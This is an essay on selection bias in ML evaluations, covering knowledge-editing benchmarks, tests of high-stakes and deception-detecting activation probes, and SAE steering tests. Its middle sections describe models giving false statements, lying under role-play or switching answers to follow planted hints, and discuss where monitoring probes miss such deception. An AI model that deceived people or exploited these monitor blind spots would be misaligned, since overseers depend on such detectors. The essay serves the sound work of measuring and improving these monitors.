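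Some measures don't need this filter. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) checks whether answers to unrelated questions, right or wrong, stay the same after an edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) checks whether the edited model still gives correct answers about similar subjects, but it also reports the unedited model's score. One model scored 0.18 before any edits and about 0.19 after 500, which would look like severe damage without the earlier score.

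Failed edits are also dropped for a reason, since asking about the league can't show whether the new fact has spread if the model still answers that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain. But this excludes cases after the intervention, which carries the same risk as splitting a survey experiment by something measured after treatment. Each method is scored only on its successful edits, which may be the easy ones.

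### What RippleEdits kept

Cohen and colleagues disclose both filters. For each combination of model and method, they kept an edit only if the edited model produced the new answer, and kept a follow-up question only if the unedited model had answered it correctly. The table shows what remained of two of the benchmark's three sets, one of facts recently added to Wikidata and one of facts about popular subjects.

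| Model | Recent edits kept (of 2,000) | Questions kept | Popular edits kept (of 1,000) | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 853 | 29% | 722 | 71% |
| GPT-J | 801 | 33% | 760 | 76% |
| GPT-NeoX | 989 | 45% | 828 | 86% |
| LLaMA | 847 | 44% | 784 | 87% |
| GPT-3 | 822 | 55% | 665 | 94% |

The known-fact filter removed far more questions about recent facts than about others, probably because most of the recent questions concern obscure subjects. A score on the recent set therefore measures performance on the better-known part of that set.

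Except for GPT-3, the edit counts are averages over several editing methods, so readers can't tell how many edits each method got right. This matters for the paper's main comparison, in which the best scores came from a simple baseline that leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this baseline averaged 82.5% on random facts, compared with 48.7% for ROME, which changes the weights.

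The baseline would still lead if moderately fewer of its edits had succeeded than ROME's. On average, 796 of the 1,000 random edits remained for LLaMA after filtering. If that was also ROME's count, then with all 1,000 edits included, the baseline would score below ROME only if fewer than about 470 of its own edits had worked. But Cohen and colleagues left the baseline out for GPT-2 and GPT-J because at most 20% of its edits could be tested on those models. The known-fact filter is the same for every method on a given model, so failed edits probably caused the shortage. The finding that prompting works best therefore doesn't cover the two models on which its edits seem to have failed most often.

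### How the successful-edit filter can reverse a ranking

Suppose a team tries two methods on the same 1,000 edits and asks the model one follow-up question about each edit. Method A succeeds on 900 edits, and the model answers 540 of those follow-up questions correctly (60%). Method B succeeds on only 400 edits, but the model answers 300 of those follow-up questions correctly (75%). B scores higher if the team counts only successful edits. Over all 1,000 edits, A scores higher, with both the edit and the follow-up answer correct in 54% of cases, compared with 30% for B.

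As with the two steering vectors compared earlier, B may not even be better on the cases both methods handle. If B's 400 successes are all easy edits that A also makes, A could pass the follow-up on 320 of them (80%) and still score lower than B under the filter, because A's score would also include the harder edits it made.

Park and Jo encountered this problem with real edits. They studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. MEMIT, an extension of ROME, often failed on these models when the new answer was several tokens long. They corrected for this by also training each edit on partly filled-in answers, then tested MEMIT with and without the correction on 100 popular edits from RippleEdits. The table shows the results for logical generalisation, which covers facts that follow logically from the edit.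 The last column is the product of the other two.

| Model and method | Edits that worked | Follow-up success among those | Both, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, MEMIT | 18% | 33% | 6% |
| LLaDA, corrected | 58% | 14% | 8% |
| Dream, MEMIT | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Dream, corrected | 70% | 22% | 15% |

Among successful edits, follow-up success is less than half as high with the correction, but the filter could account for the entire drop. Park and Jo warn against blaming the correction, because the corrected version succeeded on many more edits, and generally on harder ones. On the edits where both versions succeeded, their scores were identical, at 33% for LLaDA and 50% for Dream. This is only weak evidence that the correction does no harm, since the comparison covers just nine LLaDA edits and eight Dream edits. The figures in the last column are also rough, because only some edits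 had a question of this type.

### Edits that are already true

Too little filtering can also inflate a score. If the model already gives the answer an edit is meant to produce, the edit counts as a success even if it does nothing.

In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) checked how often models already gave the answer an edit was meant to teach, using samples from two common datasets. In ZsRE, a set of factual questions where the edits are towards the true answer, GPT-J already gave that answer in 38% of cases and a Llama 2 chat model in 58%. In CounterFact, where the new answers are false and deliberately unlikely, the figures were 0% and 2%. In the usual tests, which cover only the next few words, edit success was up to 40% higher when the model already gave the new answer or the edit corrected an error the model had made.

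CounterFact has a different weakness, which is that most of its edits didn't replace a fact the model knew. GPT-J knew the original fact in only 8% of cases and the Llama model in 18%. Rosati and colleagues found that replacing a known fact was slightly harder. A team that claims to overwrite knowledge should therefore check that the model knew the old fact before the edit.

The effect of testing edits on facts the model already knows depends on how well the editing method works. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that an unedited Llama 2 model scored 47%, 37% and 61% on three common test sets. On the third, WikiBio, a constrained form of fine-tuning called FT-L raised the score from 61.4% to 66.7%. If FT-L changed none of the correct answers, it fixed only about 14% of the wrong ones. ROME scored 95.9% on the same set, so it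 fixed at least 89% of the wrong answers, even if all its failures were on those questions.

Huang and colleagues then built a benchmark from questions that each model had answered wrongly, so every method starts from 0%. FT-M, another form of fine-tuning, had scored 100% or just below on the three older sets but reached only about 60% on the new one for two of the three models. Most of this drop must come from the new questions or from how the answers were produced and scored. The filter can't explain it, because a method that gets every question right also gets every question in a subset right, as long as the scoring stays the same.

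The scoring rule also affects how many edits count as already true. Jung and colleagues report that an unedited Llama 3.1 model scored 28% on ZsRE. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) report 2.7% for an unedited Llama 3 model, counting a success only if the generated text contains the new answer and leaves out the old one. The two models differ, but stricter scoring probably explains part of the gap. A team should filter cases with the same prompts and scoring it uses in the final test. Otherwise, it may drop or keep the wrong ones.

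### Scoring and case selection in the 2025 re-evaluations

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing can correct mistakes that models make on ordinary questions. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets into a benchmark called QAEdit, and tested each model only on the questions it had got wrong. For Llama 2, this left 12,715 questions, or 66%. Six editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of them, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

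It would be easy to blame the drop on the filter, since the older tests included questions that the models could already answer. But Yang and colleagues also ran the methods on unfiltered ZsRE and scored both datasets in the old way and the new way. These are the averages over three models:

| Dataset | Old scoring | New scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, all questions | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| QAEdit, only questions the model got wrong | 95.6% | 38.9% |

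Changing the scoring lowered the average by 52 points on ZsRE and 57 on QAEdit. Switching from ZsRE to QAEdit made no difference under the old scoring and lowered the average by 5 points under the new one. Most of the drop therefore comes from how the answers were generated and scored.

The comparison doesn't isolate the filter, because the two datasets also contain different questions. A cleaner test would score the edits on all of QAEdit. If the edited Llama 2 model had answered every excluded question correctly, its score would have been 59% instead of 38.5%, so the filter could still have a large effect on the reported score.

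Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama 3 and the same 3,000 questions throughout. The old tests ask the bare question and use teacher forcing, which means the model sees the correct answer up to each token and only has to predict the next one. They also cut the output to the length of the correct answer and give credit for each matching token. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

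| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions added to the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Second model judges the answer right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0% |

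The questions stay the same throughout, so case selection doesn't cause these drops. For four of the five methods, the largest drop came from letting the model decide when to stop. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, drifted off topic or added something false. Cutting the output to the right length hides these errors. Deleting incoherent answers from a steering test has a similar effect, but it removes whole cases rather than part of every answer. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without task instructions, letting the model decide when to stop lowered ROME's score by 48 points instead of 23.

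Whether these errors should count depends on the claim. A correct answer followed by repetition might be enough to show that an edit reached the model's weights, but it wouldn't be acceptable to someone trying to correct a chatbot.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, a second re-evaluation, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same edits with different questions. They ran nine methods on four datasets, with 2,000 edits each. After editing a model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", they also gave it the same sentence ending in "is not". On a version of CounterFact, MEMIT made Llama 3 produce the new answer 98.2% of the time for the normal sentence and 69.4% of the time for the negated one. On another dataset the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%, so how often the model gave the new answer despite the negation differed greatly between the two datasets.

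Liu and colleagues conclude that editing relies on shortcuts between a name and an answer. Models may also ignore "not" in sentences about facts they learned in training, so running the negated test on those facts would show how much of the problem comes from editing. Whatever the cause, an edit can pass the usual check for a successful edit even if the model gives the new answer whenever the name comes up. A stricter check would leave a different set of edits for the follow-up questions.

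### What editing papers did in 2026

Several papers from 2026 avoid the successful-edit filter in their main scores. *SCAN* and *Beyond Local Edits* define edit success as an average over all attempted edits. *Beyond Local Edits* does the same for rephrased questions, so a failed edit lowers the score instead of being excluded.

The filter is still used mainly in work with RippleEdits, whose original protocol includes it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports edit success alongside the ripple-effect scores, as Park and Jo do.

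Papers deal in two ways with edits whose target answer the model already gives. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps only examples that the unedited model gets fully wrong, so any score above zero is due to the edit. Jung and colleagues include the unedited model as a row in their results, where it scored 30% on a set drawn from RippleEdits but less than 1% on CounterFact. A baseline row keeps every case in the test but doesn't show which ones the model already got right before the edit. These papers are too few to show how common either practice is, but they show that either can be reported well in little space.

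Papers sometimes leave out methods that failed, and readers may not notice. Park and colleagues omitted two methods from their main table because only 0–1% of the methods' edits succeeded, although they say so and give the results in an appendix. It would be clearer to keep such methods in the table with their low scores.

### How to report edits and follow-up questions

The team should first run the unedited model on every edit prompt and follow-up question, scored as in the final test. It then records which edits the model already gives the new answer for, which old facts the model can recall, and which follow-up questions depend on facts it can't recall. For a claim about correcting errors, the team drops the edits the model already gives the new answer for. For a claim about ripple effects, it can also drop the follow-up questions that depend on facts the model can't recall. The team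 makes both decisions before any editing, so that every method is tested on the same edits and questions.

The team then applies every method to every remaining edit and reports three numbers for each method: the share of edits that worked, the share of follow-up questions answered correctly among those edits, and the share of all edits that both worked and led to correct follow-up answers. If an edit has several follow-up questions, the team can average over them first so that edits with many questions don't dominate the result. With one score per edit, the third number is the product of the other two. The third number is best for ranking methods, and the second helps explain why a method does well or badly.

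A method that does nothing passes every question whose answer should stay the same, so these questions need particular care. In the comparison by Jung and colleagues, GRACE left every unrelated answer on CounterFact unchanged, but only 6.5% of its edits worked. On ZsRE, the unedited model averaged 0.52 across edit success, rephrased questions and unrelated questions, far above ROME's 0.04 after 1,000 edits in a row. Scoring the three measures separately and then averaging them therefore rewards inaction. The combined score should count a success only if the edit worked and the other answer stayed the same.

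The team can also compare the methods on the edits that all of them made, as long as it reports how many there are. This shows whether one method spreads its edits better than another, but only for edits that every method can make. Adding one weak method can shrink that set to almost nothing, so comparing methods in pairs is usually better.

Comparing several models is harder because each one knows different facts. The team can give each model its own set of cases and report the set sizes, or use only the cases that pass the filter for every model. A shared set makes the scores comparable, but it tends to contain famous facts if the filter keeps what every model knows, and hard questions if it keeps what every model gets wrong. When Yang and colleagues tested 1,000 edits in a row, they used questions that all three of their models had got wrong, so these questions were harder than those in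 their tests of single edits.

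## Dropping ambiguous cases from tests of probes

Teams that test probes often leave out cases whose correct label is unclear. Suppose a probe is meant to flag conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. A question about chest pain clearly counts and a question about where to have dinner clearly doesn't, but people may disagree about a question on contesting a fine. If the team drops ambiguous questions like this one, the score covers only cases that were easy to label, and those are often easy for the probe too.

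### AUROC and the detection rate

A probe gives each case a score, and a higher score means the case is more likely to have the property the probe looks for. Cases that have the property are positives, and the rest are negatives. The usual summary of how well the scores separate the two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests probes that detect faulty tool calls, explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

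AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but using a probe as a monitor requires one. A common choice is the threshold at which 1% of negatives set off an alarm. The share of positives above that threshold is the detection rate at 1% false alarms, also called recall or the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most positives at this threshold. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that this detection rate can matter more than AUROC where monitoring is costly and the stakes are high.

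### Why test builders drop unclear cases

Wrong labels lower the score of a good probe, just as a wrong answer key lowers the score of a good editing method. Dropping the cases where the labeller was unsure should remove many of these errors.

Deception is especially hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers need examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and don't yet have them. A model that misleads someone may be repeating a trained response without aiming to create a false belief. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest.

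These are good reasons to leave a case out of a test, but a deployed probe has to score every conversation. It can pass doubtful ones to a person or a larger model, but that takes time and money, and the test should show how many doubtful conversations to expect.

### How much the unclear cases can matter

Suppose a probe's scores average 2 for clear positives, 0 for clear negatives, 1.2 for ambiguous positives and 0.8 for ambiguous negatives. Scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and ambiguous cases make up 40% of each class.

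For two normally distributed groups with this spread, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between their averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0.92 for pairs of a clear positive and a clear negative, 0.80 when one of the two is ambiguous, and 0.61 when both are. These three kinds of pair make up 36%, 48% and 16% of all pairs, so AUROC over all the cases is 0.81.

| | Clear cases only | All cases |
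|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 37% | 14% |
| False alarms at the threshold set on clear cases | 1% | 3% |
| Detection rate at that threshold | 37% | 28% |

The detection rate falls much further than AUROC. Ambiguous negatives score higher than clear ones, so the team must raise the threshold from about 2.3 to 2.8 to keep false alarms at 1%, and most positives then fall below it. If the team keeps the threshold it set on clear cases, it gets three times as many false alarms as it expected from its test.

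The earlier identity for kept and excluded cases also works for AUROC if the units are pairs of one positive and one negative case. Dropping 40% of each class drops 64% of the pairs, so worst-case bounds are nearly useless. An AUROC of 0.92 on the clear cases is compatible with anything from 0.33 to 0.97 on the full set. The team has to run the probe on the ambiguous cases to find out more.

### High-stakes conversations

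In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. They generated the training conversations with GPT-4o and took the test conversations from six existing datasets, including medical reports, social media posts and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

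GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence. The researchers removed conversations with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8, and labelled the rest low-stakes (1–3) or high-stakes (8–10). They describe the same filter for training and test data, although one passage in the appendix gives a confidence limit of 6 for the test sets. They then balanced each test set so that half the cases were high-stakes.

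The best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.92 on the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes shouldn't be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, but could be a first filter that takes little compute.

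The paper doesn't report how many conversations the ambiguity filter removed. The researchers drew roughly 1,000 to 4,000 from each source, but balancing also removed some, so readers can't tell from the final sizes whether the middle band was a tenth of the conversations or half.

Even after filtering, people disagreed about many of the labels. The researchers rated about 20 conversations from each test set, with two people rating each one. The two agreed on whether the stakes were high or low 78% of the time overall, and 58% of the time on Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural knowledge. GPT-4o's confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether people will find a case clear.

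McKenzie and colleagues remark that probes perform worse on conceptually ambiguous datasets, where annotators also agree less. Two of their datasets fit this pattern, with an AUROC of 0.90 on Aya Redteaming and 0.95 on Anthropic's set of conversations, where annotators agreed 80% of the time. But agreement was 85% on the mental health posts, where the probes did worse than almost every language-model monitor. With six datasets and so few ratings, the pattern is only suggestive. The datasets were also filtered before the comparison, so it can't show how the probes handle the conversations that the filter removed.

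The filter probably matters most for the researchers' two-stage monitor, in which the probe passes the conversations nearest its median score to a language model. If conversations with middling stakes also score near the median, the second stage would receive many of them in practice, but it received none in the test. The second stage's measured benefit may therefore be too high or too low. The probe's training data also excluded conversations rated between 4 and 7.

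The result applies to conversations that GPT-4o confidently places at either end of the scale. To support a claim about monitoring all of a chatbot's conversations, the test would also need to include those in the middle.

### Keeping only extreme ratings and stable beliefs

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that a model believes are false. Most of their training data consists of transcripts containing a contradiction that a reader can see. They also wanted to know whether the probes could detect lies that a transcript doesn't reveal, so they had to establish what the model believed.

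One test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. A judge model from another country rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to contain a falsehood. The researchers counted answers rated above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest, and left out the rest, which made up 81–92% of the answers, depending on the model.

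The researchers tested the probes on these extremes by appending the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing each probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion parameters or more, and between 0.61 and 0.80 on the smallest model.

The strict cut-offs excluded most of the answers that the judge considered deceptive. For Kimi K3, the largest model, the judge graded 69% of answers deceptive, but only 10.4% scored above 90, so the test used about one in seven of the deceptive answers. The appendix's example of deception, an answer about Hong Kong's 2019 district council elections, was also excluded because its judge score was 85. The probe rated this answer much more deceptive than an honest answer to the same question, which suggests that testing the probe on the middle band would be informative.

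The cut-offs also meant that only 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model, still had honest answers. If nearly all the honest answers concern two topics, a probe could separate them from the deceptive ones partly by topic. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals understate the variation between questions. Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same question would be a stronger test, but few questions may have enough of both.

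The reported false alarm rate also covers only the clear cases. With a threshold set on other data, two of the probes flagged 86–100% of the deceptive answers from the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, and at most 4% of the honest ones. The paper gives no alarm rate for the answers in between. If 900 of every 1,000 answers were in that group and a probe flagged 30% of them, it would raise 270 alarms, far more than the clearly deceptive answers could produce, and someone would have to decide what to do with each one.

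The other test measured the model's beliefs directly. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question ten times without any pressure and kept it only if the model chose the same letter every time. They then added a hint that the answer key marked a particular letter as correct. If the model abandoned its original choice to follow the hint, they counted the answer as deceptive. They removed answers that mentioned the answer key, since those would reveal the label. They also tried each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get both an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

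Requiring ten identical answers is a sensible way to establish a belief, because a model that alternates between two answers isn't clearly lying when it gives one of them. Some uncertain cases still pass. A question on which the model gives its most common answer 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing, and one at 90% has a 35% chance. The result applies to fairly stable beliefs that the model abandons without mentioning the hint. It doesn't show how the probe would respond when a model is unsure and states one option as fact, which users may encounter often.

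Both tests scored every probe on the same answers, whereas the successful-edit filter gives each editing method a different set. The filters could still favour one probe over another if the probes differ in how well they handle unclear cases.

### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Spectrum bias affects studies of diagnostic tests when the people in the study are easier to tell apart than the patients doctors see. A blood test may easily separate people with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers, but doctors use it on people with vague symptoms, who may have early cancer or another illness.

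*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) measured this bias by comparing studies of the same tests. Its measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies that recruited patients with the disease and a separate control group reported odds ratios three times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

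For example, a test that correctly classifies 80% of people with the disease and 80% of those without it has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make the test look 87% accurate in both groups.

*Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) looked separately at studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Those studies had odds ratios 4.9 times as high, enough to make the 80% test look like a 90% one. But the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone can't establish that the design inflates accuracy.

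A test that uses only cases a judge scored above 90 or below 10 is designed much like a medical study that compares severe cases with healthy controls. The medical figures show that the effect can be large, but the factor of three may not hold for probes. A team can measure the effect for its own probe by also testing it on the cases in between.

### Clear cases can still be hard

Dropping ambiguous cases raises a score only if cases that are hard to label are also hard for the probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) filtered strictly for clarity and still produced a difficult test. They asked three models factual questions, both as ordinary assistants and in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. They kept a question only if every model answered correctly as an assistant and clearly contradicted the facts when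 playing the role, and one of the researchers checked the results by hand.

Many of the eight earlier probes tested did poorly, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the same role-play prompt. The probes had partly learned to recognise things that usually accompany the truth, such as following instructions. There was no doubt about which answers were true, so ambiguity can't explain these failures. But the filter excluded characters who hedge or only half accept a false belief, and such characters may be common in real conversations.

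A perfect score on one kind of case is also weak evidence about another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the wrong one. Two probes trained on conversations with allies identified the number perfectly in new conversations with allies. When both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. The true number and the expected answer were always the same in the training data, so neither the training nor the perfect scores distinguished the number from the answer.

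The probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which several of these studies build on, are a less artificial example. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that the original probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading. They used the same prompts to train a probe on a smaller model, and it had an AUROC of 0.374 on questions where the model was under pressure to lie about well-known facts. The gap shows that a team can't assume a probe will do nearly as well on the cases the team left out, though it doesn't measure the effect of any filter, because the model and the kind of deception both changed.

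### Scoring cases without a clear answer

The best objection to this is that an ambiguous case has no right answer. If reasonable people are evenly split on whether a conversation is high-stakes, calling either answer from a probe an error is arbitrary.

This is true of some unclear cases but not of others. "High-stakes" is a vague term, so better information won't settle every conversation near the boundary. Whether a model contradicted its own stable belief, by contrast, may have a definite answer that the labeller doesn't know. A judge score of 50 could mean that an answer is half true or that the judge can't tell. If more research would settle the label, a team that drops the case may be hiding a real error.

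Labels can record these differences. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) had annotators choose between "deceptive", "non-deceptive" and "unclear", and rate their confidence in the label as low, medium or high. A team with labels like these can report a probe's score on the confident labels and then show how the score changes as less confident ones are added.

If cases are rated on a scale, a team can test a probe on those in the middle without forcing them into a class. The team takes pairs of cases whose ratings differ by a minimum amount and counts how often the probe gives the higher-rated case the higher score. The probe's score for a conversation rated 5 can't be marked right or wrong by itself, but it should usually be lower than the score for a 9 and higher than the score for a 1. The minimum gap should be larger than the noise in the ratings. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, GPT-4o's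 ratings differed from human ones by an average of 1.6 points, so a one-point gap could easily be noise, while a four-point gap would usually reflect a real difference.

The datasets by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues already include a deception score for each response. McKenzie and colleagues used these scores to check whether deception correlates with high stakes. Reanalysing a probe on graded scores like these would take little work.

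The team should report the score for unclear cases separately, because an average over all cases could hide that a probe is excellent on clear cases and no better than chance on the rest. If the team has several ratings per case, it can also compare the probe with individual raters. A probe that agrees with the majority on 70% of unclear cases is doing well if individual raters do so on 72%.

A team can measure the alarm rate on ambiguous cases without labels by running the probe on every case it dropped, at the threshold it would use in practice, and counting the alarms. In the worked example, the threshold that gives 1% false alarms on clear negatives would set off an alarm on about 10% of ambiguous cases if half of them were positive. Those alarms would take time to review, even though it may be debatable whether they are mistakes.

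### What a half-and-half balance does to precision

Test builders also often balance the classes, as McKenzie and colleagues did. Unlike dropping ambiguous cases, removing negatives at random until they match the positives in number leaves the remaining negatives as hard as before. AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate therefore stay the same, apart from chance.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does change. Let π be the share of positives, D the detection rate and A the false-alarm rate:

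precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)A)

The table uses the rates from the high-stakes study, 43% detection and 1% false alarms.

| High-stakes share of conversations | Correct alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,150 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 430 | 90 | 83% |
| 1% | 43 | 99 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 100 | 4% |

The same probe has a precision of 98% in a balanced test and 30% where one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes. If ambiguous conversations also raise the false-alarm rate to 3%, as in the worked example, the 30% falls to 13%, even if the probe still detects 43% of high-stakes conversations.

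The area under the precision–recall curve, another common summary, has the same weakness. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* points out that guessing scores 0.5 on this measure in a balanced test but only 0.01 when 1% of cases are positive. The paper therefore divides the area by the share of positives to compare models with different error rates.

Balancing the training data is a separate decision and can improve a probe. On a set of spam emails, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* found that one type of probe often detected more positives when trained on balanced data. The team can still test that probe on data with a realistic share of positives.

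Balancing a test set by discarding negatives also makes the false alarm rate harder to measure. The smallest test set in the high-stakes study has 86 conversations between doctors and patients, 43 of them low-stakes. One false alarm among those 43 is a rate of 2.3%, so a 1% limit allows none, and the detection rate depends on the score of the single highest-scoring low-stakes conversation. A team that wants to measure detection at 1% false alarms needs at least several hundred negatives and should keep all the ones it has.

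## Choosing features, strengths and prompts for steering tests

A steering test involves more choices than a probe test, because the team also decides what to steer with and how strongly. Teams often make these choices after reading some steered text, so results they have already seen can easily influence the score they report.

### Filtering features by their effect on the output

Researchers often choose an SAE feature for steering by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature is active on words about hair, they expect amplifying it to make the model write about hair. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that this method can fail. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it weakly had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. Amplifying another feature produced a coherent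 sentence about a girl with messy hair, although the words that activated it had no apparent connection to hair.

Arad and colleagues therefore give each feature an output score, which takes one short test. They first project the feature's direction through the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and find which of the 20 tokens ranks highest among all possible next tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate:

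P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. A feature scores about 0.8 if amplifying it makes one of its 20 tokens the most likely, with a probability of 0.8, and about 0 if all 20 remain improbable.

To test the score, the researchers drew 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma models. They steered with each feature on 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", and counted how often the feature's 20 tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens the model generated. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 among features with an output score of at least 0.9. A much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4.

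As a control, they drew ten random subsets of each size and found no significant improvement. This result was almost guaranteed, because a random subset has the same expected average as the full set, but it does show that chance alone rarely produces a gain this large. A comparison within the later layers is more informative, because high output scores occur mostly there and the filter might only have been picking late features. In those layers, the unfiltered average was about 0.8 and the filtered average was again 1.1 to 1.4, so filtering by score helps beyond the choice of layer.

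A harder problem is that the filter and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. If a feature makes "hair" likely after one neutral opening, it will probably make "hair" appear after others, and "In my experience," is also one of the 50 test openings. Filtering by output score is therefore close to selecting on the outcome. AxBench's ratings for concept, fluency and relevance are a more independent check because a language model assigns them. Each rating and the combined score run from 0 to 2. The table shows the results on Gemma-2-9B.

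| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues base their claim of a two- to threefold improvement on a comparison between their filtered scores and the scores AxBench reported. Their own run without a filter also scored higher than AxBench reported, which they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with that run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the gain over AxBench's reported score came from rerunning the benchmark.

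The paper doesn't give the number of concepts left at each threshold, but its mean scores set an upper limit. Scores can't be negative, so the fraction of concepts kept times their mean score can't exceed the mean over all concepts. At layer 20, the mean was 0.546 for the concepts that passed the strictest filter and 0.293 for all concepts, so the filter kept at most 54% of them. At layer 31, it kept at most 82%.

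The concepts removed by the filter matter when the paper compares steering methods. At layer 31, the filtered SAE features scored 0.470, while ReFT-r1, a method that learns its directions from labelled examples, scored 0.401 across all the concepts. If a concept without a usable feature counts as zero, the SAE features score below ReFT-r1 once the filter removes more than 15% of the concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.072, so neither method is the obvious choice for someone who only wants the concept in the text.

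### Plotting the score against coverage

A coverage curve shows how the average score changes as a filter keeps fewer features. The team ranks all the features by the filter, calculates the average score of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plots each average against the share kept. Every curve ends at the unfiltered average, where all the features are kept. If the ranking doesn't predict the scores, the curve is roughly flat, but if it does, the average rises as the filter tightens.

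Reporting the whole curve also prevents the team from choosing the threshold that makes its results look best. At layer 20 in the table above, tightening the filter from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the score, but tightening it further to 0.1 raised it sharply. A paper that reported only one threshold could have supported the conclusion that a tighter filter lowers the score or that it raises it, depending on the threshold chosen.

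Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, drew coverage curves for 500 pairs of a concept and a feature in Gemma-2-2B. They had built an AI agent, DAFI, that investigates one feature at a time to work out which inputs activate it, which tokens it promotes, and how the two are connected. In 71% of the 215 features with reliable descriptions of both inputs and promoted tokens, the tokens did not express the same concept as the inputs. For example, one feature was active on text about tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu.

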